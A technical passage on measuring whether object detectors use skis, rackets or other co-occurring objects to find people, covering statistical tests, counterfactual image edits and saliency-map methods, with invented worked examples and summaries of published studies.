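In the invented test from the previous section, the detector found 92% of 1,000 people with skis and 88% of 800 people without. If the results for each person were independent, the 95% interval for the four-point gap would be 1.2 to 6.8 points. If results for people in the same image had a correlation of 0.3, the interval would widen to 0.7 to 7.3 points. Either way, the gap would probably be real, but it could be too small to matter.

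Very large samples have the opposite problem. With 194,909 pedestrians, Khoshkdahan and colleagues could expect a difference of about half a point between bent and straight elbows to pass a standard significance test. They therefore also report Cohen's *h*, which measures the size of a gap between two rates without regard to the number of people:

$$h = 2\left|\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - \arcsin\sqrt{p_2}\right|$$

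They treat an effect size of 0.2 or more as medium to high for pose. At a threshold of 0.25, the average effect size was 0.16 for legs and 0.12 for elbows. The gap between 82% and 62% in the opening example gives an effect size of 0.45, which is large even though the detector ignored both rackets and skis.

The tester should also resample false persons by image, because one photograph of a crowded ski rack might produce a dozen of them. In the earlier example, the hallucination gap was 0.15 false persons per image. If each false person were independent, the interval would run from about 0.09 to 0.21, and clustering in a few images would widen it. Resampling fails when a cohort has no false persons, because every draw also has none and the interval has zero width. The tester should then use an exact interval.

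## Removing objects or people from the image

Matching and regression can account only for properties that someone has recorded. A tester can avoid much of this problem by making a counterfactual image, which is a copy of a photograph with one thing removed, added or moved, and comparing the detector's output on the two images. If the tester removes the skis from a photograph of a skier, her size, pose and lighting stay the same, so any change in her "person" score comes from the missing skis or from the editing itself, and these two causes are hard to tell apart.

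Editing also helps because few photographs show skis without people. COCO's 2014 validation set has 984 images that contain both, and removing the people from each one can produce a copy that shows only the skis.

### The paired tests

The tests use a photograph in which a labelled person is wearing labelled skis. Each edit starts again from the original.

1. Run the detector on the original. Record the score of the highest-scoring "person" box that has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the skier's label.
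2. Remove the skis without changing any of the skier's own pixels, and record her score again.
3. Remove the skier and leave the skis. Record the score of the best "person" box where she stood, if there is one.
4. As a control, remove an area of the same size and shape elsewhere, about as far from the skier's body as the skis are. Record her score.
5. Cut out the skier and place her on a plain background, once with her skis and once without. Record both scores.

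Removing the skis from a photo of a skier shows whether the detector needed them to find that skier, while removing the skier shows whether the skis and the rest of the scene are enough to produce a "person" box. A detector could pass one test and fail the other, for example by finding every skier without her skis but still reporting a person above skis left in the snow.

A "person" box that remains after the skier is removed could also come from her shadow or faint traces of her outline. Another copy, with both the skier and the skis removed, helps to separate these causes. If the box appears in the skis-only copy but not in the empty one, the skis are the likely cause. The original and these three copies show the same four combinations as SPIRE's cohorts, but within a single scene.

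Photographs of a lone skier are the easiest to interpret. Most detectors discard a box that overlaps a higher-scoring box of the same class, a step called non-maximum suppression. Removing a skier from a group photograph may therefore cause the detector to keep a box that it previously discarded, such as one on a friend standing behind her.

When removing the skis from an image of a skier, the tester should mask them along their outline. A rectangle around them would also cover the skier's boots and shins, and detectors miss pedestrians far more often when an ankle is hidden.

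Filling a patch of blank snow with more snow is a weak control because it changes the picture very little, whereas removing the skis deletes two long dark shapes. If only removing the skis lowers the score, the detector may be reacting to the bigger change. A better control is to remove something conspicuous that has little to do with people, such as a rock of similar size. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, similarly compares removing objects that matter to the question with removing objects that don't. The tester could also replace the skis with two planks of the same length and colour. If the score stays high, the detector may be responding to any pair of long parallel shapes.

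The plain background separates the effect of the skis from that of the snow, which the cohort comparisons could not do when everyone with skis stood in snow. The versions with and without skis have similar cut edges and the same background, so the pasting should affect their scores about equally. The difference between the scores therefore estimates how much the skis alone contribute.

### Score change and detections lost

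Two measures summarise the results for a set of skiers:

$$\text{score change} = s_{\text{edited}} - s_{\text{original}}$$

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{\text{people found in the original but not in the edited copy}}{\text{people found in the original}}$$

The tester should run the detector with a very low threshold, such as 0.01, so that a box whose score falls from 0.6 to 0.2 still appears in the output. If no box remains, the tester records a score of zero. To calculate the share of detections lost, the tester uses the finished product's threshold instead.

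The invented results below are for 500 skiers whom a detector found at a threshold of 0.5.

| Version of the photograph | Mean "person" score | "Person" box at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 500 |
| Skis removed | 0.79 | 460 |
| Control area removed | 0.85 | 485 |
| Skier removed, skis kept | 0.09 | 45 |
| Skier and skis removed | 0.03 | 15 |

Removing the skis makes the detector lose 8% of the skiers, and the control edit makes it lose 3%, so the net loss is 5 percentage points. The net score change is −0.07 − (−0.01) = −0.06. After the skier is removed, a "person" box remains in 9% of the copies with skis and 3% of the copies without, so the skis account for about 6 percentage points.

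The control is essential here because the test began only with people the detector had found. Even an edit that raised and lowered scores at random would make the detector miss some of them, and there were no missed people for it to start detecting. If the tester also includes skiers the detector missed at first, the test can show new detections as well.

To check whether the net loss could be due to chance, the tester can look at the skiers the detector lost after only one of the two edits. Suppose it lost eight skiers after both edits, 32 only after the removal of the skis, and seven only after the control. If the edits were equally harmful, the 39 skiers lost after only one edit should split about evenly between the two. A split as uneven as 32 to seven would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tests.

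The raw score change tends to be larger for people with middling scores. Drops from 0.99 to 0.97 and from 0.50 to 0.25 are both changes of about 1.1 in log odds, although the second is more than ten times as large in raw score. Reporting the change in log odds, or separately for small and large people, shows whether the skis matter more for people who are hard to see.

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, used a stricter criterion for an image classifier trained on COCO. They expected the score for a class to be higher when some other object was missing than when the object itself was. For people and skis, this means

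$$s(\text{person present, skis removed}) \ge s(\text{person removed, skis present})$$

The classifier broke this rule in 34% of cases. The rate was above 50% for tennis rackets and above 90% for computer mice, even though the classifier's average precision was above 0.8 for both. A person detector that broke the rule would be relying more on the skis than on the body.

### A seal detector as a model

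The closest recent example of these tests on a detector is in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had trained a YOLOv9 detector to find harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. Of 76 test images, 44 had a detection with a score of at least 0.40. They erased the detected seals and used an image generator to fill the gaps with ice or water. The detections disappeared in 36 of the 44 images (82%).

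They also report that detections persisted in the other eight images with a mean score of 0.108, down from 0.696. But 0.108 seems to be the average over all 44 images, with each lost detection counted as zero. If so, the remaining boxes averaged about 0.59 (0.108 × 44/8), and the detector was nearly as confident as before wherever it still reported a seal. Reporting the share of detections lost separately from the scores of the surviving boxes would make this clear.

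The edits removed only seals that had scored above 0.40, and in some images removing one seal raised the score of another. Some of the eight remaining detections may therefore have been of real seals. In a test on people, the tester should remove every visible person, whether or not the detector found them.

Aghakishiyeva and colleagues concluded that the detector relies on the shape of the seal. The removals alone don't establish this, because a detector that needed both a seal and ice would also have lost its detections. Their second test, which placed the 44 sets of seals on 15 new backgrounds each, including offices and cities, gives better support. The detector lost its detections in only 42 of the 660 composites (6.4%), although beaches were an exception, with losses of 32%. The detector also falsely detected seals on some backgrounds, such as clouds and photo studios.

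### Grey masks on COCO

In a 2018 study, Nemes and Jordan applied the removal test to all 80 COCO categories, using a separate greyed-out copy of 5,000 validation images for each. Where a mask overlapped an object of another category, they left the overlapping pixels unchanged. They tested Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, a faster one-stage detector, and measured how much of its original AP each category kept.

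| Target | Detector | Original AP | AP kept with people hidden | AP kept with the target itself hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowboard | Faster R-CNN | 0.305 | 34.8% | Within 9% of the original |
| Snowboard | YOLOv2 | 0.164 | 60.0% | 87.7% |
| Skis | Faster R-CNN | 0.200 | 70.9% | 75.5% |
| Skis | YOLOv2 | 0.086 | 84.9% | 86.5% |
| Baseball bat | Faster R-CNN | 0.242 | 75.6% | 53.0% |
| Baseball bat | YOLOv2 | 0.165 | 70.2% | 82.9% |
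| Skateboard | Faster R-CNN | 0.478 | 86.6% | 22.8% |
| Skateboard | YOLOv2 | 0.325 | 80.5% | 44.4% |

Hiding people reduced the detection of snowboards and skis more than hiding the snowboards and skis themselves did. This is strong evidence that both detectors used people to find this equipment. However, people are much larger than skis, so hiding them also changed far more of the image, and there was no control that hid an equal area of something else.

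Nemes and Jordan list the ten categories that each detector found most accurately and about 15 whose detection depended most on other objects. "Person" is on neither list. Umbrellas are last on the second list, with a change of about 12% in Faster R-CNN's AP. If that list is a complete ranking, hiding any single other category changed the AP for people by less than that, which would rule out only a very large effect.

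The grey masks also preserve outlines. With Faster R-CNN, stop signs kept 57.5% of their AP when they were masked, presumably because a grey octagon on a post still looks like a stop sign. Skis kept three-quarters of theirs, so the detector evidently still recognized two thin grey strips as skis much of the time. Bears kept only 0.1%. If a person detector used skis as a cue, the grey strips might work almost as well as visible skis, and a test with grey masks would underestimate the detector's reliance on them. Masking the person instead has a similar flaw. A grey silhouette standing on skis has the shape of a skier, so a "person" box on it would not show that the skis caused the detection.

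Even a perfect mask would have told Nemes and Jordan little about people, because most people in COCO have no skis. At the rates given earlier, 5,000 COCO images contain about 11,000 people, and about 130 of the images show both skis and people. With four people per image, that makes roughly 520 people near skis. Suppose that removing the skis made the detector miss 20% of them, which would be a serious fault. The effect on recall for all people would be

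$$\frac{0.20 \times 520}{11{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

AP for people would probably fall by a similar amount. A change that small is easy to miss in these data, where hiding dogs raised the AP for bears by 1.1%. The AP for skis doesn't have this problem, because hiding people affects almost every photograph of skis. When testing a person detector, researchers should therefore measure the drop in AP only over people whose skis they have removed.

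### New backgrounds in ContextShift

*ContextShift*, the June 2026 benchmark whose compatibility measure appeared earlier, is a much larger editing study. Zlotnikov and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, YOLO26M, Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE on edited copies of COCO's 2017 validation images. They rotated, resized or moved a single object within its photograph and filled the hole it left. They also replaced the background around the labelled objects with a solid colour, a smooth gradient or blurry noise. In the main experiment, they cut the object out and placed it in a new natural scene with no detectable objects. The results below are for the detectors as released, before Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained one of them on edited images.

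The main experiment used 1,079 photographs with a single labelled object, each placed on 30 backgrounds that ranged from unlikely to typical for that object. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the number of missed objects rose by 90% for Deformable DETR and 227% for Faster R-CNN, with the other three detectors in between. False detections fell by 33% to 61%. These are relative changes, so their importance depends on how many objects the detectors missed originally. A rise of 227% could take the miss rate from 5% to 16% or from 20% to 65%.

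Zlotnikov and colleagues then checked whether each missed object still had a low-scoring box or had none. They counted an object as having a box if a box scoring at least 0.01 overlapped it with an IoU of at least 0.5.

| Compatibility of object and background | Change in objects with a candidate | Change in mean score of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Second fifth | −7.3% | +0.3% |
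| Middle fifth | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| Fourth fifth | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| Highest fifth | −9.9% | −0.6% |

They concluded that an unfamiliar background mainly stops the detector from proposing a box, and only slightly lowers the scores of the boxes it does propose. Lowering the score threshold therefore recovers only some of the missed objects.

The contrast between the two columns is probably weaker than it looks. The score column includes only objects that had a candidate both before and after the edit. If the objects that lost their candidate had started with average scores and counted as zero afterwards, the mean score in the lowest fifth would have fallen by about 25%. A box whose score dropped from 0.6 to 0.005 would also count as a missing candidate, although the change is in the detector's confidence. A ski test should report both quantities and include lost boxes in the overall score change.

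"Person" is one of the 30 classes in the main experiment, but Zlotnikov and colleagues don't report results for each class. Separate results for people still wouldn't show whether a detector relies on skis. Each photograph in this experiment had only one labelled object, so those of people contained no labelled skis to remove. The edit replaced everything except the labelled object at once, including snow, trees and sky. The experiment can therefore show that a detector depends on the surroundings as a whole, but not which object in them it depends on.

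Moving the object within its own photograph is closer to a ski test, because the rest of the scene remains. This raised misses by 16% on average, ranging from almost no change for YOLO26M to 41% for Faster R-CNN. The average combines the effects of the new position, the filled hole where the object was and the edge around the pasted object, and it again covers all classes together.

To check that their results didn't come from the editing, Zlotnikov and colleagues also sorted the objects in unedited images into fifths by how well each suited its scene. Misses were 29% to 66% more common in the least compatible fifth than in the middle fifth, and 8% to 23% more common in the most compatible fifth. The pattern resembles the one in the edited images, but the mix of classes could differ between fifths, and they don't report it.

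The groups probably differ in their mix of classes. The compatibility score depends only on the object's class and the type of scene, and people are about 30% of the labelled objects. People appear in nearly every kind of scene, so their scores are probably close to zero, which puts them in the middle group. Classes with strong ties to particular scenes would fill the groups at either end. Suppose a detector misses 20% of people and 40% of other objects, whatever the scene. If people make up half of the middle group and a tenth of the least compatible group, the miss rates are 30% and 38%. The least compatible group's miss rate is then 27% higher, even though the detector ignores context. Comparing people only with people would remove this problem.

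### How an edit can mislead

Every editing method that removes an object has side effects, so the best choice is the method whose side effects would distort the test results least.

| Edit | Main risk | Consequence for the ski test |
|---|---|---|
| Grey mask along the outline | The shape remains | Ski-shaped strips may still raise the "person" score |
| Grey box | It covers neighbouring pixels and looks unnatural | The score may fall even if the skis don't matter |
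| Inpainting | The fill may contain a new object or traces of the old one | Painted-in legs could keep a "person" box in place |
| Pasting | The edges, lighting or scale may look wrong | The score may fall because of the cut-out's appearance |

Grey boxes are quick to make and can reveal a strong dependence, as with the racket classifier, whose answer changed 63% of the time when boxes covered the people. For smaller effects, it is usually better to use inpainting, which fills a chosen region with content that suits the rest of the photograph. *What Do They See?* (2026), a study of driving models, recommends inpainting over colour fills, blurring and pasted covers because the result stays closer to the models' training images. A change in the output is then more likely to come from the missing object than from an odd-looking patch.

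But inpainting models also learn from photographs in which skis nearly always come with people. A model used to fill the space above a pair of skis might well paint another skier there. More generally, according to *CrimEdit* (2025), simple inpainting models often put unwanted objects in the gap, and prompts such as "empty" or "background" don't reliably prevent it. Newer tools learn from pairs of photographs with and without an object, and can also remove some of its visual effects, such as its shadow.

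Traces of the removed object are harder to notice. A skier leaves a shadow and tracks in the snow, and both could lead a detector to report a person after the skier is erased. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) discarded an edit if any remaining evidence identified the object, such as a red glow from the tail lights of an erased car. To choose among three removal tools, the researchers had five people rate 100 sample edits.

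The fill can also leave traces. *Where and Who?* (2017), a study on predicting where a person would fit in a scene, used Photoshop to erase people from COCO photographs. Because the fill sometimes contained repeated patches, the study blurred the whole image to keep its model from learning them instead of the scene. Blurring would ruin a detector test, so the tester has to inspect the edits and discard the bad ones.

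As with the cohorts that contain no people, that inspection should happen before anyone sees the detector's output and without a person detector.

Three further checks can show whether a result comes from the editing:

- Shetty and colleagues flipped the mask of the removed object horizontally and inpainted that part of the image instead. In their examples, a model that labels every pixel gave nearly the same output as for the original, but a very different one when they removed the object itself.
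- In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, the researchers asked the same editing model to preserve the image instead of removing anything. For skis, the editor would redraw the skis in place. If the "person" score falls anyway, the editor is responsible.
- *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) repeats all 1,306 removals with a second inpainting model of a different type. The main differences remained statistically significant.

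If the skier is in the middle of the photograph, a flipped mask may land back on the skis, so shifting the mask sideways works better.

Pasting an object into an image has a different problem, because it can change detections elsewhere in the image. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018, *The Elephant in the Room*) cut objects out of COCO photographs, pasted them at many positions in other photographs and compared the boxes before and after. With a moderate matching requirement, the original detections changed noticeably at 20.6% of positions. When the pasted object covered none of the original detections, they still changed at 4.5% of positions. Rosenfeld and colleagues list several possible reasons, including sharp edges, wide receptive fields and non-maximum suppression.

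Their experiment with a half-hidden cat shows that even a plain background needs a control. YOLOv3 had labelled the cat a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the box didn't change the label, but also blacking out the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat corrected it to "cat". When they put random noise outside the box, the label became "dog". The *ContextShift* results also varied with the type of plain background, with misses rising by an average of 13% for solid colours and 32% for blurry noise. A solid colour is therefore a reasonable first choice, and repeating the test with two or three colours would show whether the result depends on the colour.

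A tester could also add skis to someone who has none and see whether the "person" score rises. However, a study of street scenes suggests that generated objects need new labels. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used a generator to paint unusual objects onto roads. At an IoU of 0.5, the detector Grounding DINO, given the prompt "object", found 86% of the real objects in the original images and 84% of the generated ones. But average recall over stricter IoU requirements was 74% for the real objects and only 33% for the generated ones. Mütze and colleagues suggest that the generated objects weren't realistic enough. The objects may also not have filled the regions set aside for them, in which case a well-placed box would match the label poorly.

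### What removal tests have found about people

Two older studies each include one suggestive case. Shetty and colleagues show a photograph with a small person and a clearly visible kite. Their classifier gave "person" a higher score after they erased the person than after they erased the kite. This case is relevant to person detectors because it tests whether the "person" score depends on another object, and the people in such photographs are as hard to see as distant skiers. But it is a single photograph, and the model was a classifier that didn't have to place a box.

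In the other case, Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted a keyboard into a photograph of hot dogs, and one of their detectors reported a person near it. They took this as a sign that the detector had learned something about which objects appear together. Keyboards often appear with people, but the pasted keyboard also covered parts of other objects, which might have caused the detection.

No removal test from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a detector's results for the person class. The seal study covers one animal, *ContextShift* combines results across classes, and the other recent studies test models that drive, describe scenes or answer questions. There is therefore still no measurement of how much a "person" score falls when the skis are removed, or how often a detector still draws a "person" box when the skier is removed.

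A first measurement would not need new photographs. Most of the 984 images mentioned earlier are in the training set of COCO's 2017 release, but its validation set should still contain the roughly 520 people near skis estimated above. Not all of them will be wearing skis, and even fewer will be alone in the photograph, but there should be enough to reveal a large effect. Photographs from outside COCO could supply any further examples needed.

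## Reading explanation maps

Before running a removal test, a tester has to suspect that the detector relies on a particular object. A saliency map can help identify such objects because it marks the pixels that affected a detection, wherever they are in the photograph.

The maps in Microsoft's dashboard come from D-RISE (Detector Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), which Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues introduced in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020). It extends *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), a method for image classifiers. Both methods need only a model's inputs and outputs, so a tester can use D-RISE without access to the detector's internals.

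### How D-RISE builds a map

To explain one "person" box, D-RISE follows these steps:

1. Keep or drop each cell of a 16 × 16 grid at random, with equal probability, and stretch the grid to the size of the photograph. A random shift stops the cell borders from always falling in the same places. The result is a mask.
2. Blank out the parts of the photograph that the mask drops.
3. Run the detector on what remains, and compare each box it proposes with the original box. The similarity of the closest match becomes the mask's weight.
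4. Repeat this with about 5,000 masks.
5. Multiply each mask by its weight and add up the results.

Pixels that tend to be visible when the detector still finds the person end up with high totals. The similarity between the original detection *t* and a proposed box *j* is

$$s(t,j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j) \times \frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t\rVert\,\lVert P_j\rVert} \times O_j$$

Here *L* is the position of the box, *P* is the list of class probabilities, and *O* is the objectness score, the detector's estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind. The middle factor is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 if their probabilities are in the same proportions and 0 if they have no class in common. Suppose the original detection has a probability of 1 for "person", and a proposed box has an IoU of 0.8 with it, probabilities of 0.6 for "person" and 0.3 for "skis",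 and an objectness of 0.9. The cosine is 0.6/√(0.6² + 0.3²) = 0.89, and the similarity is 0.8 × 0.89 × 0.9 = 0.64.

The cosine ignores the overall size of the probabilities. If hiding the skis reduced "person" from 0.9 to 0.3 and every other class by the same factor, the cosine would stay the same. The objectness score may reflect the drop, but D-RISE omits it for detectors that don't produce one, including Faster R-CNN. For those detectors, the map could miss a large fall in confidence unless the list of probabilities has an entry for "no object". Replacing the cosine with the "person" score would be safer for a ski test.

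The invented example below uses four masks for a skier's "person" box in a photograph with only three regions. The objectness factor stays at 1.

| Mask | Visible regions | Best match: IoU | Best match: cosine | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Body, skis and background | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Body | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 3 | Skis | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4 | Background | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

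The body is visible in masks 1 and 2, so its total is 0.95 + 0.81 = 1.76. The skis get 0.95 + 0.20 = 1.15, and the background gets 0.95 + 0.04 = 0.99.

The background's total looks high for a region that contributes almost nothing because D-RISE adds up the weighted masks without subtracting a baseline. A region with no effect is visible in about half of the masks, so it receives about half of the total weight. Here, that half is 1.00. Subtracting this baseline gives +0.76 for the body, +0.15 for the skis and −0.01 for the background. Each of these values is also the average mask weight when the region is visible minus the average when it is hidden.

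Two checks by Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the maps reflect the detector and not just the photograph. When they randomized the detector's weights, the maps became unintelligible. They also trained YOLOv3 on COCO images in which a coloured dot marked a top corner of every fire hydrant's box. The dot could then cause the detector to report a hydrant in empty background, and the map for that false hydrant highlighted the dot. The direct equivalent for a person detector would be a map of a false "person" box above unattended skis, which would probably be more informative than a map of a correctly detected skier.

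Resolution limits what the maps can show about skis. In a photograph 640 pixels wide, each of the grid's 16 columns is 40 pixels wide. Skis are usually much thinner, so a mask that hides them also tends to hide the boots and nearby snow. A distant skier 20 pixels high could fit in one cell with her skis, and D-RISE could not then separate the two. Distant skiers are also the people whom skis are most likely to help the detector find. Petsiuk and colleagues used a 30 × 30 grid for some maps, but finer grids need more masks, and 5,000 masks already took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN.

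### Maps for people and for their equipment

In Microsoft's maps for "person", the strongest pixels lay on the person. In the map of a skier, most of the skis had no strong pixels. In the map of a tennis player, part of the racket was coloured, but less intensely than the player. Microsoft concluded that surrounding objects contribute less to the detection than the person does.

The maps for the equipment spread further, from the skis to the skier's legs, from the surfboard to the water, and from the tennis racket to the player, although the most salient pixels in the racket's map were on the racket itself. Microsoft suggested that these co-occurring objects might bias the detections.

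This contrast fits the COCO counts, which suggest that people are a better cue for skis than skis are for people. But some of the spread could come from the coarse masks, because skis touch boots and a racket touches a hand. Coarse masks could also explain the coloured part of the racket on the "person" map. The examples cover only a few of the 44 photographs in the set, and skis without strong colour may still have contributed. In the four-mask example, the skis have a fifth of the body's value and would look pale beside it.

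Averaging maps over many images avoids relying on a few examples. Petsiuk and colleagues cropped and aligned the maps for all detections of each COCO class and averaged them. For "person", the upper body was the most salient part. For "sink", saliency was high above the box, where the tap usually is, because COCO's labels don't count the tap as part of the sink.

However, the average for "person" can't rule out an effect of skis, because skis appear in fewer than 5% of COCO's images of people. If skis had a value of 0.15 in those images and zero elsewhere, their average would be about 0.007, or 1% of the body's 0.76. Averaging only over skiers would prevent this dilution.

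### Tracing a "person" score to skis

Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, found that skis, surfboards and stop signs contributed positively to individual "person" detections by SSD, a one-stage detector trained on COCO. They analyzed the network's internals to measure these contributions.

The method first learns a concept direction for skis, which is a weighted combination of the channels in a layer of the network. Each channel responds to some visual feature. The method uses images in which skis are outlined to find weights that make the combination respond where the skis are.

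The second part is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with the score of one detection and divides it among the units of the preceding layer according to how much each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

*R* is the relevance of a unit, *z<sub>ij</sub>* is what unit *i* contributed to unit *j*, and *z<sub>j</sub>* is the sum of all contributions to *j*. If a unit with a relevance of 0.8 received three-quarters of its input from one source and a quarter from another, the first source gets a relevance of 0.6 and the second gets 0.2.

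Motzkus and colleagues interrupt this process at the chosen layer, keep only the relevance that lies along the "skis" direction, and trace it back to the pixels. The resulting map shows where ski-related features supported the "person" score. In their printed examples, the positive values are concentrated on the skis, surfboard and stop sign.

This is direct evidence about the person class, but only for selected images. Motzkus and colleagues don't report how many "person" detections showed such contributions, or how large the contributions were compared with the body's. They also don't compare them with the contribution of an object that should be irrelevant to people. This omission matters for the stop sign, which people don't ride or carry. The detector might associate stop signs with streets and therefore with pedestrians, or the method might find some positive contribution from almost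 any visible object.

It is also uncertain whether the "skis" direction represents only skis. Nearly every photograph it could be learned from also shows legs just above the skis, and each feature carries information from its surroundings. A feature located on the skis might therefore respond to skis with boots on them, which would make it partly a detector of people. Motzkus and colleagues similarly found that the directions learned for wheels favoured wheels of a particular size, orientation and vehicle type. For the "person" test they used Net2Vec, which learns from outlines and usually locates a concept better than the alternatives they tried, but they caution that even this doesn't guarantee the right meaning.

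In checks of the maps for the concepts "eye" and "wheel", deleting the highlighted pixels first lowered detection scores faster than deleting random pixels. The equivalent check here would be to delete the highlighted ski pixels and see whether the "person" score falls.

### Switching features off

In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) also changed the features themselves. They treated each channel as a separate concept and used LRP to find where in the image it mattered. In one late layer of YOLOv6, they found that some of the 512 channels contributed to "person" detections by responding to the background. These channels responded to kites, horses, beaches, and surfboards in splashing water.

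Three background channels were switched off, one after another, and the change in the detector's output was measured. Switching off "person" channels affected surfboard detections more than switching off "surfboard" channels affected person detections. In some photographs, switching off three "person" channels was enough for the detector to miss the surfboard.

Dreyer and colleagues expected this difference because 97% of the training images with surfboards also showed people, while only 5% of the images with people showed surfboards. People appear in many settings, so the detector has more chances to learn features that work without a surfboard. The comparison is useful because it tests both directions in the same detector with the same procedure.

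However, a channel can respond to several things. One that responded to waves around boats also responded to the folds of blankets on beds and to birds' feathers. Switching off a "surfboard" channel may therefore remove information about water, or even about the surfer, so the result doesn't show the effect of the surfboard alone.

Small average effects can also hide large individual ones. Switching off three channels for dogs reduced the output for frisbees by only about 6% on average in images with dogs. But when Dreyer and colleagues inpainted a dog out of one photograph, the detector missed the frisbee. That edit removed the whole dog rather than switching off three channels, which may account for some of the difference. Similarly, a detector could miss a barely visible person if the skis were removed.

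### Why both findings can be true

Microsoft's maps show where the strongest evidence for the "person" score lay, whereas Motzkus and colleagues asked whether one object contributed to the score at all. This is why the two sets of maps appear to conflict about whether other objects matter.

In the four-mask example, the body contributes 0.76 and the skis 0.15. A map of all the contributions would show a bright body and pale skis. If a method first filters out everything unrelated to skis and then stretches the colours to fill the scale, the skis become bright, although their contribution is still 0.15. Neither map shows whether the detector would still detect the skier if the skis were removed.

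The studies also used different detectors and photographs. Even a single detector could rely little on skis when a person is in full view and heavily on them when the person is half hidden, so results from a few images of each kind could differ.

### When a map misleads

In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, the saliency map and the removal test support opposite conclusions about the tennis-racket classifier described earlier. From the map for one photograph, a reader might conclude that the classifier wasn't relying on the player. Yet when Plumb and colleagues removed the player, the classifier no longer detected the racket, and when they removed the racket but left the player, it still detected one.

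That map was made with gradients, not D-RISE. Gradients measure how the score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. A player in a slightly brighter shirt still looks like a player, so the score may barely change, even if removing the whole player would change it completely. This is a plausible reason for the mismatch, though we can't tell from one photograph how often it happens.

D-RISE can miss a cue too. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, trained a detector on data in which 70% of the images had a square marker just outside the upper-right corner of an object's box. The detector came to rely on both the objects and the marker, but for an aeroplane the D-RISE map highlighted only the marker, not the aeroplane itself. A weaker cue, such as skis, could disappear from a map in the same way.

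Plumb and colleagues also object to the work of reading the maps, since a reader has to interpret each one and then decide whether many such interpretations form a consistent pattern. A removal test gives a number that needs much less interpretation.

### Pixels that act together

D-RISE gives each pixel a value averaged over many random masks. That average can hide how the body and skis work together. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024), a study of image classifiers, describes an interaction as the joint contribution of two parts of an image minus their individual contributions. With only two regions, and *f* for how well the detector recovers the original detection, this is

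$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{body}) - f(\text{skis}) + f(\text{neither})$$

The following values are invented.

| | Neither visible | Body only | Skis only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skier in full view | 0 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.25 |
| Faint skier | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | +0.50 |

For the skier in full view, the interaction is negative because the body and skis provide much the same information. Removing the skis lowers the value by only 0.05. For the faint skier, neither region is enough alone, and removing the skis lowers the value by 0.60.

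D-RISE would underestimate this difference because its masks hide the body half of the time, so it averages the effect of the skis with and without the body. In the first photograph, the effect is 0.05 with the body and 0.30 without it, so D-RISE would give the skis 0.175 above its baseline. In the second, the effects are 0.60 and 0.10, so it would give them 0.35. It would therefore overstate the loss from removing only the skis in the first photograph and understate it in the second.

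Yamauchi and colleagues developed VX-CODE to account for joint effects. It divides the image into patches, hides them all, and reveals the one that best restores the original detection, then the one that helps most in combination with the first, and so on. For a faintly visible skier, it might reveal part of the body and then the skis, because a second patch of the body would add less. VX-CODE can also choose patches in pairs, which helps when neither patch is useful alone, or start with the full image and hide patches instead.

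In the test with the planted marker, VX-CODE identified both the aeroplane and the marker. In another example, a person caused a detector to misplace the bounding box around a bicycle, and VX-CODE highlighted the person's face and legs.

Yamauchi and colleagues report that VX-CODE improves on earlier methods by up to about 19% in insertion and deletion tests. An insertion test reveals the most important pixels first and measures how quickly the original detection returns. VX-CODE chooses its patches to restore the detection as quickly as possible, so its strong results on this test are partly due to its design. Its values also depend on what replaces the hidden patches, such as black or a blur, and an image with only two visible patches looks very different from the photographs the detector was trained on.

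For detectors in the DETR family, *EIVE* (2026) explains each detection separately. Its tests measure the effects on class confidence and box position separately. A test of whether a detector relies on skis would benefit from doing the same, because skis might help the detector classify a body as a person without affecting where it places the box.

### A measure for the whole test set

Instead of judging maps by eye, a tester can calculate how much of the saliency falls on the person. If *a<sub>p</sub>*⁺ is the saliency of pixel *p*, with negative values set to zero, and *M* is the set of pixels inside the person's outline, then

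$$\text{share on the person} = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} a_p^+}{\sum_{p} a_p^+}$$

Motzkus and colleagues use this measure for concepts such as wheels. Dreyer and colleagues calculate the opposite, the share that falls outside an object's box. For skiers, an outline works better than a box, which often includes part of the skis. The tester should also calculate the share that falls on the skis, because the area outside the skier also contains other people, snow and anything else the detector might use.

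The D-RISE result depends heavily on the missing baseline. Suppose that in the four-mask example the body covers 10% of the photograph, the skis 2% and the background 88%.

| Region | Share of the image | D-RISE total | Total minus 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 10% | 1.76 | 0.76 |
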